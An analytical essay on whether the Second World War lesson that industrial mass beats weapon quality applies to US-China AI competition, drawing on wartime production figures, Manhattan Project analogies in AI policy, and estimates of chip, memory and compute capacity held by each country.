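# Whether the Second World War Lesson That Mass Beats Quality Applies to AI Competition

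## What the Second World War lesson says

In the Second World War the Allies, chiefly the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, built far more weapons than Germany, Italy and Japan, and they won. Many writers have drawn from this the general rule that mass beats quality in a contest between great powers. Mass is the quantity of usable resources that a side can field and replace, which in 1943 meant tanks, aircraft and ships. A qualitative edge is superior performance per unit, such as a tank with thicker armour and a longer-ranged gun. The rule now also appears in arguments about competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI), where people disagree about whether more chips, electricity and users should beat better AI systems. Whether the rule applies to AI depends on why it held in the 1940s, to the extent that it did.

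The rule that mass beats quality emerged soon after the war. Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the US War Production Board, published a balance sheet of munitions output in 1946. He thought its "cold figures" probably conveyed the essentials of the war as well as a longer discussion would. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) quotes this remark near the start. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, gives the popular version, that in a war of endurance with equal political will on both sides, "mass will smother higher quality but inferior numbers".

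### The production figures

The economic historian Mark Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998) lists each great power's output by year. These are his counts for 1944, when German production peaked.

| Country | Combat aircraft | Tanks and self-propelled guns |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 74,100 | 20,500 |
| Soviet Union | 33,200 | 29,000 |
| Britain | 22,700 | 4,600 |
| Germany | 34,100 | 18,300 |
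| Japan | 21,000 | 400 |

The three Allies together built about 2.4 times as many combat aircraft as Germany and Japan, and about 2.9 times as many armoured vehicles. Counting aircraft without regard to size understates the Allies' lead. Acquisition Talk's *Aircraft production during WWII* (2020) notes that fighters made up more than half of Japan's reported output in 1944 and 75 per cent of Germany's, while American industry was shifting towards heavy bombers. A B-17 bomber had four engines, compared with one on a Messerschmitt 109 fighter.

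Two German tanks, the Tiger and the Panther, are the usual examples of quality. Panzerworld's *Armor Production Numbers*, an enthusiast's compilation, lists 1,349 of the original Tiger and 5,987 Panthers. The usual counts for the main Allied tanks are some 49,000 American Shermans and more than 80,000 Soviet T-34s, though the T-34 figure includes tanks built after the war. The resulting ratio is more than seventeen to one, but the comparison is lopsided because it leaves out most German armour. Harrison's wartime totals for tanks and self-propelled guns of every kind are 231,600 for the three Allies and 46,300 for Germany, or five to one.

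The Hoover Institution essay makes the same mistake on a smaller scale. It compares 24,000 T-34s with 1,800 Panthers in 1943. But 24,100 is Harrison's figure for *all* Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns that year, and the matching German figure is 10,700. Comparing these totals reduces the ratio from thirteen to one to a little over two to one. The Allied advantage was large, but seldom as large as popular comparisons suggest.

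### What historians add

Harrison divides the war in two. Until late 1941 or some point in 1942, German and Japanese fighting skill repeatedly defeated a richer coalition. The war then became one of attrition, in which each side wore down the other's forces and had to replace its own losses, and output and population began to count for more than skill. Quality still mattered. Harrison thinks that with equal numbers the German and Japanese forces would have remained capable of winning throughout, and he notes that the British and Americans spent 1942 and 1943 building up a three-to-one advantage over the forces facing them. On this account, the quality of the German and Japanese forces determined how large an advantage the Allies needed, and the Allies had the resources to build it.

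Size alone was not enough either. China had about three times the population of Japan and its colonies and 1.4 times their GDP, yet its economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937. Richard Overy, who wrote *Why the Allies Won* (1995), makes a related criticism of historians who treat output figures as a sufficient explanation. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Victory Under Scrutiny*, he finds this crude even as an argument about material, since more is not necessarily better. The New York Review of Books quotes his conclusion that the Allies "turned their economic strength into effective fighting power" and their people's moral energies into a will to win.

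The historian Phillips O'Brien offers a more radical revision in a VoxEU column drawing on his book *How the War Was Won*. He argues that the great land battles destroyed rather little equipment, and that Allied aircraft and ships settled the war far from the front. They kept weapons from being built by cutting off raw materials, bombed the factories, and strained the Axis so badly that it came to lose as many aircraft on the way to the front as in combat. By his figures, the German army received only about a third of German munitions output, and tanks were usually closer to 5 per cent of the total than to 10.

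In *World War II*, a review of the book, Harrison (2015) gives comparable figures for 1943 and 1944. Air and naval weapons took about 83 per cent of munitions procurement in Japan, 74 per cent in the United States, 65 per cent in both Germany and Britain, and 33 per cent in the Soviet Union. Harrison accepts much of O'Brien's argument but suspects that O'Brien pushes it too far, because a Soviet defeat would have made the air and sea war much harder and infantry had to occupy Germany before it was finally disarmed. Both men describe attrition, so their dispute has limited bearing on the lesson about mass. But O'Brien challenges the picture of mass as crude. If he is right, the mass that counted consisted of the most technically advanced equipment of the day, and the contest between Tiger and T-34 mattered little.

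The Allies sometimes had the more advanced equipment, too. They often had better radar. Their codebreakers read much of the German and Japanese cipher traffic, and their anti-aircraft gunners had the proximity fuse, a tiny radio device that set off a shell when it came near its target. Harrison writes that the Allies could not make better aeroplanes, only more of them, but his table of specifications gives some evidence against this. The fastest fighter in it is the American P-51B, at 700 km per hour, and its range of 3,600 km is more than four times that of the Messerschmitt 109G.

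The atomic bomb is the hardest case to fit into a simple rule about mass and quality. It was a qualitative breakthrough that gave one aircraft the destructive power of a raid by hundreds. But the United States needed a huge industrial effort to build it, including new plants at Oak Ridge to enrich uranium and at Hanford to make plutonium. A country without spare industrial capacity could hardly have tried. The bomb also might not have worked, and as Harrison notes, the Allies had no alternative to quantity until it did.

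### Five conditions

In the 2020 collection *The Economics of the Second World War*, Broadberry and Harrison ask whether any of this still applies. They reason that if the age of mass warfare is over, its lessons should belong to a different world, but they are surprised by how relevant those lessons remain. We can make some progress on the question by looking at the five features of the war that made numbers matter.

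1. Fighting uses units up.
2. Better units cost output.
3. The quality gap is bounded.
4. The contest is long.
5. The weaker side cannot quickly copy the better design.

A high rate of production helps most when a side keeps losing equipment. According to figures Harrison cites, Germany lost 2,000 tanks at Stalingrad, roughly a third of its tank production for 1942. An army losing equipment at that pace depends on new deliveries to stay strong. If tanks had been nearly indestructible, a stock of excellent ones from 1940 would have kept its value, and the rate of production would have mattered much less.

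Without the second condition, countries would not have to choose between mass and quality. If a better tank took no more steel, labour or factory time than a worse one, every country would build the better tank. The clearest wartime evidence that refinement reduced output comes from the eastern front. In 1942 the Soviet economy was about seven-tenths the size of Germany's, yet it produced four times as many tanks and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, rejects the obvious explanations (a more productive industry, richer resources, better preparation before the war) and attributes the gap to production methods. The German forces kept demanding more specialised weapons and constant redesign from an industry with strong craft traditions, while Soviet commanders accepted a few robust types made in very long runs. In January 1944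 German factories were still making 42 types of aircraft to the Soviet Union's 18; reforms under Albert Speer, the armaments minister, then cut the German number to five. Harrison grants that the evidence is imperfect, and his argument by elimination is weaker if he overlooked another explanation. Still, the gap in 1942 is too wide to explain without the production system.

Greater numbers can make up for inferior quality only when the gap in quality is small enough for extra production to offset. Among the sixteen fighter models in Harrison's table, the fastest flew about 36 per cent faster than the slowest. In 1944 the United States built three and a half times as many combat aircraft as Japan. Speed is only one attribute of a fighter, and there is no simple way to convert one ratio into the other, but they suggest that a pilot in a worse aircraft, with enough companions, remained a threat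 to a pilot in a better one. Weapons that arrived late in the war, such as the jet-powered Me 262, widened the gap in quality, and the atomic bomb widened it beyond what greater numbers could offset.

Mass also takes time to build. The United States devoted 1 per cent of its national income to the military in 1939, when Germany devoted 23 per cent. The American share reached 11 per cent in 1941 and 42 per cent in 1943. A war that ended in 1941 would have been over before the United States used most of its industrial capacity, and Germany and Japan had planned for something like that. Overy, whom Harrison quotes, writes that "no rational man in early 1942 would have guessed at the eventual outcome". The Axis lost its chance of a quick victory because its enemies refused to give in and managed to delay defeat, neither of which was a matter of production totals.

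The remaining case is copying, where the "weaker" side is the one behind in design, whatever the size of the country. In 1941 German troops in Russia met Soviet tanks superior to their own. Germany began producing its new medium tank, the Panther, only in 1943. Panzerworld lists none for 1942 and 1,771 for 1943. By then German designs were ahead, and Soviet engineers had to catch up. If either army could have put the other's best tank into production within a week, both would soon have used the same tank, differing only in how many they had. Mass would have decided the outcome more surely than it did, but the war would not have shown whether mass beats quality.

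### Compute, models and weights

Applying these conditions to AI requires a few definitions. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large file of numbers, called its weights. In training, a computer runs the model on text, images or practice problems, measures how far the output falls short of what the developers want, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question, writing software or steering a drone. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

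Training and inference both need compute, or computing capacity, which in practice means specialised chips and the electricity to power and cool them. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and training one takes a great deal of compute.

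A developer that is behind can acquire abilities without inventing them from scratch. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. A competitor can still use distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers, without ever seeing the weights. Distillation transfers some of the stronger model's abilities, though not necessarily all of them.

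In AI competition, mass and quality could each mean several things. Mass might be the number of chips a country has, the electricity it can supply them, the number of copies of a model it can run at once, the number of firms and government offices that use AI in ordinary work, or the number of drones an army can launch and replace. Quality might be the speed of one chip, the difficulty of the problems one model can solve, or how accurately one drone finds its target. A country can easily lead on some of these and trail on others.

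In AI, the closest equivalent to a tank is perhaps a running copy of a model, and the closest equivalent to its blueprint is the file of weights. The parallel is loose, because a T-34 blueprint was useless without steel, a tank factory and months of tooling, whereas the chips that ran the old weights one day can often run new ones the next. Compute can also increase either mass or quality, since a developer can use the same chips to run more copies of its current model or to train a better one. Saying that one country has the mass and the other the quality therefore means very little without defining the units.

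## How the war is used in arguments about AI

People who cite the Second World War in arguments about AI usually point to a famous episode rather than production figures. One is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Another is the "arsenal of democracy", Franklin Roosevelt's name for an America that would arm the enemies of the Axis. Critics of military spending prefer Germany's late "wonder weapons", which cost a great deal and changed little. Each episode is used to support a policy, and the policies sometimes conflict.

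### The Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes unusually direct official use of the war. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. In the first of its *Recommendations*, the commission asks Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI loosely, as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but adds that such systems would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher bar.

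They also ask for multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating" for goods in the AI supply chain. DX is the highest priority in the federal system for allocating industrial supplies, and firms must fill DX orders before their other orders. The commission therefore wants to use the methods of wartime industrial mobilisation to achieve a breakthrough in quality.

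A race to AGI also requires a competitor. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commissioners judged the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another. That judgement covers emerging technologies in general and does not establish that China is racing towards AGI. On the day the report came out, a freelance journalist objected in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* that the commission had only "threadbare evidence" for its proposal. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2024) quoted a critic named Moretti, who complained that Washington had come to treat almost all technology from China as a security threat. The Manhattan Project comparison nevertheless appeals to both American parties. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, called for a similar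 effort in a speech quoted in Foreign Policy's *Why Washington Fixates on AI*.

President Trump made the same comparison a year after the commission did, but for a different purpose. His executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform, train scientific models on government datasets, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department must also list at least twenty problems to work on, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

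The order does not mention AGI. It also provides no funding, since its main steps are "subject to available appropriations". Trump asks officials to seek international scientific collaboration and to report on publications each year, whereas the Manhattan Project was secret. He mainly borrows the urgency of the 1940s, though there is also some institutional link, because the Energy Department's national laboratories grew out of the bomb programme. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of his administration also compared the mission to the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian and is arguably the closer match.

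Trump also calls the Manhattan Project "instrumental to our victory in World War II". Germany had surrendered more than two months before the first atomic test, so the claim can apply only to Japan, and historians disagree about how much the bomb contributed to its surrender.

Jack Burnham and Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) that enthusiasts such as Energy Secretary Chris Wright have misread the Manhattan Project. In their account, the bomb came from decades of public spending on basic science, openness among scientists in allied countries (Britain above all), and America's appeal to physicists as fascism grew in Europe, not from three years' work. They think the real lessons are about talent and steady research funding, and that China is applying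 both.

This argument is partly right, since no crash programme could have created nuclear physics from nothing. But it explains why the United States could attempt a bomb better than it explains why the attempt succeeded. Much of the open science was available to Germany too. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, but Germany never built anything like the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

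In *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, the economist Pippa Malmgren (2026) welcomes the Genesis Mission as part of an overhaul that would take control of science away from an establishment she sees as fallible and self-protective. Her examples are discoveries that experts first ridiculed, such as Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's finding that bacteria cause ulcers. She approves of upending the traditional way of funding research, while Burnham and Fixler want the government to keep funding basic research steadily. The Manhattan Project is an odd symbol for a revolt against scientific authority, since it employed a good share of the most eminent physicists alive at the time.

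In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. *Trump, mossa strategica*, a commentary published soon afterwards in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, likened this to Roosevelt's decision in 1942 to hand the bomb to the military. This use of the comparison rests on secrecy and executive control. The writer notes that Trump has shut Congress out, at least for now, whereas the 2024 commission had wanted Congress to found the programme.

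### The arsenal of democracy

Roosevelt used the phrase "arsenal of democracy" in a radio address in December 1940, when the United States was still neutral and he wanted public support for supplying Britain. Anyone who wants the country to build more of something can use the phrase. Bing West's Hoover Institution essay *Quantity Vs. Quality In Warfare* (2026), which contains the line about mass smothering quality, reports that the president and Congress now apply it to a revitalised fleet of crewed warships.

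Arguments about data centres and electricity use the same reasoning without the phrase. A column in The Blaze, *China is building power. America is still debating it* (2026), opens by claiming that the country that can generate enough electricity for the AI race will win it. The columnist wants faster permits and more supply of every kind, and praises an Energy Department plan to put data centres and power plants on old federal land, including uranium sites from the Cold War. Trump argues for data centres by citing jobs, tax revenue and rivalry with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September 2026, in a statement collected in Johnson's *Led by Trump, GOP Extol Data Centers* (2026). He had earlier written that China "could not be happier" about local opposition to data centres.

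Advocates of cheap drones use the production lesson to criticise how the Pentagon buys weapons. Analysts at the National Defense University (2025) found a persistent American bias towards "exquisite, low-quantity platforms" and presented drones as an affordable source of mass. They still saw a place for expensive systems, because some buyers need them to get through advanced defences. *The Age of Cheap War*, published on the military website Warrior Maven, argued more bluntly that the American advantage in the Second World War was "scale, not perfection" and that no single technology will win the next war, "aside from nuclear weapons".

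That exception matters for AI because the commissioners who want a new Manhattan Project think of AGI as something like the bomb. A reader who agrees with them can accept the whole argument for scale and still deny that it applies to AGI.

### Wonder weapons

West criticizes the American surface fleet, and his main historical example is a pair of German missiles. The V-1 was a small, cheap, pilotless jet, and Germany launched more than 9,500 of them at Britain. The V-2 was a supersonic ballistic missile, and Germany launched about 3,000. West writes that each V-2 cost a hundred times as much as a V-1, and that the programme used as much labour and precision machining as several panzer divisions. He concludes that Germany wasted its war potential on an exquisite weapon that was largely irrelevant to the war it was fighting.

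The example favours mass less clearly than West suggests. By the Hoover Institution essay's own figures, British defences were stopping 90 per cent of V-1s by the end, so Germany had to launch ten to get one through. Nobody could intercept a V-2 in flight. West's price ratio of a hundred to one therefore falls to about ten to one per missile that got past the defences. Many estimates put the price ratio nearer twenty to one, which would reduce the gap to about two to one. These calculations ignore accuracy and launch failures. The V-2 may well have been a waste anyway, since neither missile affected the outcome of the war, but part of its extra cost bought the ability to get past British defences.

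West then says that the United States is "repeating Germany's V-2 decision". A new destroyer costs $3 billion and can fire 30 to 35 Tomahawk missiles at China before it returns to port, which he calculates as $90 million a shot. This figure divides the whole price of the ship by a single load of missiles, although the navy expects to keep its destroyers for about forty years. The calculation makes sense only if the ship is likely to sink after its first salvo. West believes something close to this, because Chinese satellites and drones can now find ships that once hid in the open ocean. He makes a stronger comparison about defensive costs, noting that a destroyer may fire a $2 million interceptor at a $50,000 drone. He wants the money to go to large numbers of cheap, AI-directed, uncrewed systems, which now receive about 4 per cent of procurement spending.

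In this story, AI belongs with the cheap, mass-produced weapons, and the crewed warship is the wonder weapon. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use "wonder weapon" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean an AI-enabled breakthrough that might really be decisive.

### The casting problem

Who, then, is the wartime United States in the contest over AI, and who is Germany? The answer changes with the thing one counts.

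Judged by advanced chips, the United States looks like the mass producer. In RealClearWire's *The Compute Cold War* (2025), Aaron Ginn, who runs a company that sells computing capacity, gives mid-2025 forecasts that Nvidia would ship 5.2 million of its newest processors that year, while the Chinese firm Huawei would ship nearly a million weaker ones. This does not fit the wartime pattern, because the United States has both the numbers and the quality.

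In comparisons of electricity, minerals and factories, China has the role the United States had in the war. Ginn puts China's generating capacity at 2.5 times that of the United States. West compares the United States, in ships and drones, to the Germany of 1944, "entranced by engineering brilliance and unable to replace losses". Burnham and Fixler look at scientists and research funding, and say China is following the path of the wartime United States.

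If mass wins, the AI policy that follows depends on which kind of mass matters. Someone who thinks it is chips should want the United States to guard its lead by keeping them away from China, while someone who thinks it is electricity should want power plants. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy settled on the first strategy, with chips as the chokepoint. That strategy has a loose wartime precedent in the Allied campaign against raw materials and factories that Phillips O'Brien emphasises.

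Ginn thinks the relevant mass is users and developers. He writes that technical excellence is not enough, that "global adoption is the real battleground", and that every Chinese programmer who works on an Nvidia chip strengthens the American ecosystem. So he wants Nvidia to sell its chips to China and thinks the export controls are self-defeating. He has a commercial interest in the matter.

Some of these policies are compatible, since a government can build power plants and buy drones in the same year. But it cannot both sell a given chip to China and withhold it, and it cannot work out which to do from facts about Shermans and Panthers. The person drawing the lesson has to decide beforehand what counts as mass, and that decision largely determines which policy the lesson supports.

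### How historical analogies mislead

In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. They compared Vietnam with Korea, the Munich agreement of 1938, and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Khong thinks these comparisons shaped their decisions, while sceptics hold that officials use such comparisons to win support for decisions they have made on other grounds.

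His evidence is the option President Johnson chose. A wish to contain communism can explain why Johnson intervened, but not why he chose gradually increasing air attacks and 100,000 troops rather than withdrawing or using the much heavier force his military chiefs wanted. The comparison with Korea explains that choice, because Korea suggested that intervention could work but that going too far might bring China into the war.

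An argument from historical analogy reasons that if cases A and B share a feature X, and A also had a feature Y, then B will have Y too. This inference is only as good as the connection between X and Y. Khong draws on cognitive psychology to argue that officials tend to choose a past case by surface resemblance, then give weight to evidence that fits it and discount evidence that does not.

Khong lists six things an analogy helps a decision-maker do: define the situation, assess the stakes, find a policy, predict whether it will succeed, judge whether it is right, and identify dangers. The Manhattan Project can be used for all six in support of the commission's AGI proposal. In this analogy, the situation is a race to a single invention, and the stakes are a position like the one the United States held in 1945. The policy is a large state-funded programme, which should succeed because the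 Manhattan Project did. The policy is right because a democracy is arming itself against a dictatorship, and the danger is that the dictatorship gets there first.

Several of these answers look weak. The atomic bomb project had a clear finish line, a successful test explosion. AGI has no such test, especially under a definition that contains two different thresholds. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, likewise criticises the Trump administration's 2025 action plan for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races, including those to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. A country could lead in some of these races while trailing in others.

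A second difficulty is that the rival may be further behind than it seems. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. American scientists had sincerely, and for understandable reasons, believed they were in a race. Anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a reason for urgency should consider this too. The warning about danger is also one-sided, since it omits what might go wrong for the country that comes first.

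It is harder to establish whether the comparison changed anyone's mind. Khong would want to see officials use it repeatedly in private over time, which public recommendations and orders cannot show. Some evidence supports the sceptics. The commission and Trump invoked the same project a year apart, but the commission wanted a race to AGI while Trump ordered AI tools for scientists. If the analogy had produced the policies, we might expect them to be more alike. A contributor to The Strategist suspects in *Another Munich crisis* that historical analogies appeal mostly to people who are already motivated reasoners, which would explain the pattern.

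### What analogies are good for

None of this means that policymakers should stop thinking about the war. People will compare new situations with old ones anyway. According to a defence of historical reasoning in War on the Rocks, policymakers would be worse off without it because nobody has a replacement, and historians should help them use it more precisely.

Analogies are safer as a source of questions. The Hoover Institution's own discussion sheet, *Weapons* (2026), asks what the war's aircraft, tanks and ships show about quantity and quality, and whether drones change that. West's charge about the V-2 can also be turned into a question about what each weapon costs per target hit, after losses and interceptions. Analysts can estimate that cost, and the result could contradict him.

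Manhattan Project scientists understood how a uranium bomb would work well before they had enough enriched uranium to make one, and much of the effort at Oak Ridge went into producing it. This history suggests that asking which input is scarce is more useful than asking who will get there first. If AI has a comparable bottleneck, the obvious candidates are advanced chips and the electricity to run them.

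## The case that compute, chips and electricity decide

Those who treat AI competition as an industrial contest point out that developers improve their models mostly by using more compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire reports that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. He argues that the American lead in AI rests on compute alone, because China matches or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity.

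Some Chinese developers agree that compute is important. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China trails mainly in compute, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). He said the largest American models used 800 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file) at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. He also blamed the shortage of compute for China's gaps in talent and applications, since a laboratory with few chips runs few experiments and its researchers get less practice. Liang was speaking to investors, and a shortage of chips is a more flattering explanation than a lack of ideas, but it fits the spending figures. American AI firms spent ten times as much as Chinese firms on data centres in 2025, up from five times in 2022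 and 2023.

Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run and how many research ideas it can test. If this argument is right, chips and power plants play roughly the same role in AI that steel mills and tank factories played in the war, and the side with the larger industrial base should eventually have better models and run more copies of them.

### From chipmaking tools to a training run

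The industrial base for AI is a long supply chain, and a developer can start a training run only after every stage is complete. It begins with the machines that make chips. The hardest to build are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Chip factories, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, use them to produce logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging firms join logic and memory into a finished chip, server makers wire the chips together, and a data centre provides power and cooling.

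The scarcest link sets the output of the whole chain. A company with enough logic dies for three million chips and enough memory for one million can finish one million chips, and more logic dies would not help it. The same reasoning applies at the data centre:

finished chips = the smaller of (chips the logic dies allow) and (chips the memory allows)

running chips = the smaller of (chips installed) and (chips the power supply can run)

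This is why estimates of Chinese chip production vary so much. Goujon and colleagues calculate that China could make enough logic dies in 2027 for 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips on pessimistic assumptions and more than 6 million on optimistic ones. They expect a memory shortage to keep the number of finished chips below what the dies would allow.

The United States does not own most of this chain. Goujon and colleagues score each side's position in semiconductors from 0 to 4, mainly by market share. The United States gets 0.7 and China 0.6, while America's partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, get 2.5 between them. The American advantage in chips therefore belongs to a coalition, as the Allied advantage in munitions did. China is strong further down the chain, where it is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals. It also produces about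 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which goes into fibre-optic cable, and AI data centres use a lot of that cable.

The wartime lesson depended on tanks and other equipment being used up, and AI chips are not being destroyed on a comparable scale. The rate of production still matters because total computing capacity is growing so fast. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the last twelve months make up about 60 per cent of all capacity ever sold. A country that stopped acquiring chips would keep its stock but lose most of its share of the world's capacity within two years.

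### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI has published several estimates of national shares, and they look inconsistent at first. Those below come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and *Geopolitics of AI*.

| Published | United States | China | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Large AI computing systems, by location |
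| April 2026 | over 70% (five firms only) | just over 5% | AI chips at the end of 2025, by owner |
| October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | AI chips since 2022, by the country where they ended up |

The American figures are similar partly by coincidence. The April 2026 count includes chips that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own anywhere in the world, but leaves out other American owners. The October 2026 estimate uses customs records and covers chips located in the United States, including those with foreign owners.

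Estimates of China's share vary more, mostly because of smuggling. The ownership count includes chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made, but excludes those smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

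These numbers imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents, of which China had acquired about 1.2 million legally or from its own factories. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises China's share from a little over 5 per cent to about 8 per cent, while the low and high estimates give roughly 7 and 13 per cent. The customs-based figure of about 10 per cent falls within this range, and customs data may well include some smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

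The older figure of 15 per cent comes from a dataset of about 500 large systems that researchers identified from public information. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's later data on such systems and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little information is public. Even so, 15 per cent is the highest of the three shares, probably in part because it is older. Epoch finds that Chinese companies' share of ownership has fallen over time.

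Epoch's researchers estimated smuggling in two ways, both of which required a guess about hidden transactions. They first added up the cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips left the legal supply chain, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest is an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The researchers then adjusted the total for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling, but the detection rate could plausibly be anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Their second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each dealer. The medians were reasonably close, at about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

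These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow, so China uses more compute than it owns. Access to rented chips is less secure, though, because Washington could tighten the rules and force their owners to cut off Chinese customers.

### Trading numbers for quality in chips

Huawei has tried to do with chips what the Soviet Union did with tanks, using larger numbers to make up for a less refined product. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the CloudMatrix, Huawei's flagship system, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend 910C chips, about five times as many as the 72 in the Nvidia system. Each is about a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, but together they deliver almost twice the total compute. The CloudMatrix also has 3.6 times the memory capacity, but it draws 4.1 times the power, which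 works out to about 2.5 times the energy for the same amount of computing.

So the substitution works within a single system. Patel and colleagues think the power consumption hardly matters in China, which has plenty of electricity but is short of chips. They also think Huawei's networking is ahead of Nvidia's, because getting hundreds of chips to work together is a difficult engineering problem.

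Huawei's approach takes about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area to match Nvidia's performance, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for a scenario about an AI arms race. In the war, a country could usually build more tanks by accepting simpler ones. But better AI chips use less silicon, memory and electricity per unit of compute, so a country that has to rely on worse chips needs more of all three for the same compute.

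Prices show the same pattern. Epoch AI, in an analysis of whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia by 2030, assumes that Huawei's new Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory, and it matters a great deal in inference, when a model is producing answers, because the chip has to read the weights over and over. Huawei is therefore more competitive in inference than the arithmetic alone suggests.

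Linking chips also becomes harder as their number grows. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. Huawei plans a system of 8,192 chips, but its connections form a hierarchy, and data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Good software can keep most of the traffic local, but Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia.

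### Why memory caps this route

Huawei could still compete by making enormous numbers of chips, but a shortage of HBM limits how many it can make. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85 per cent of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the rules took effect. Epoch expects Huawei to have used up its share by the end of 2026.

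Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch built up this estimate from the memory available to each type of chip.

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

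Fewer than one in six of these chips would use Chinese HBM. Half would use a slower kind of memory, and Huawei has designed the 950PR for the stage of inference that slower memory affects least, when the model processes the user's question. This clever design works around the HBM shortage but cannot remove it, because generating the answer needs much more bandwidth.

Nvidia should make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, each with six or seven times the computing power. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei therefore makes less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the high end of Epoch's range.

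A comparison of Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. Epoch attributes about 80 per cent of Chinese AI chip output to Huawei. In the United States, shipments of Google's own AI chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in the whole year.

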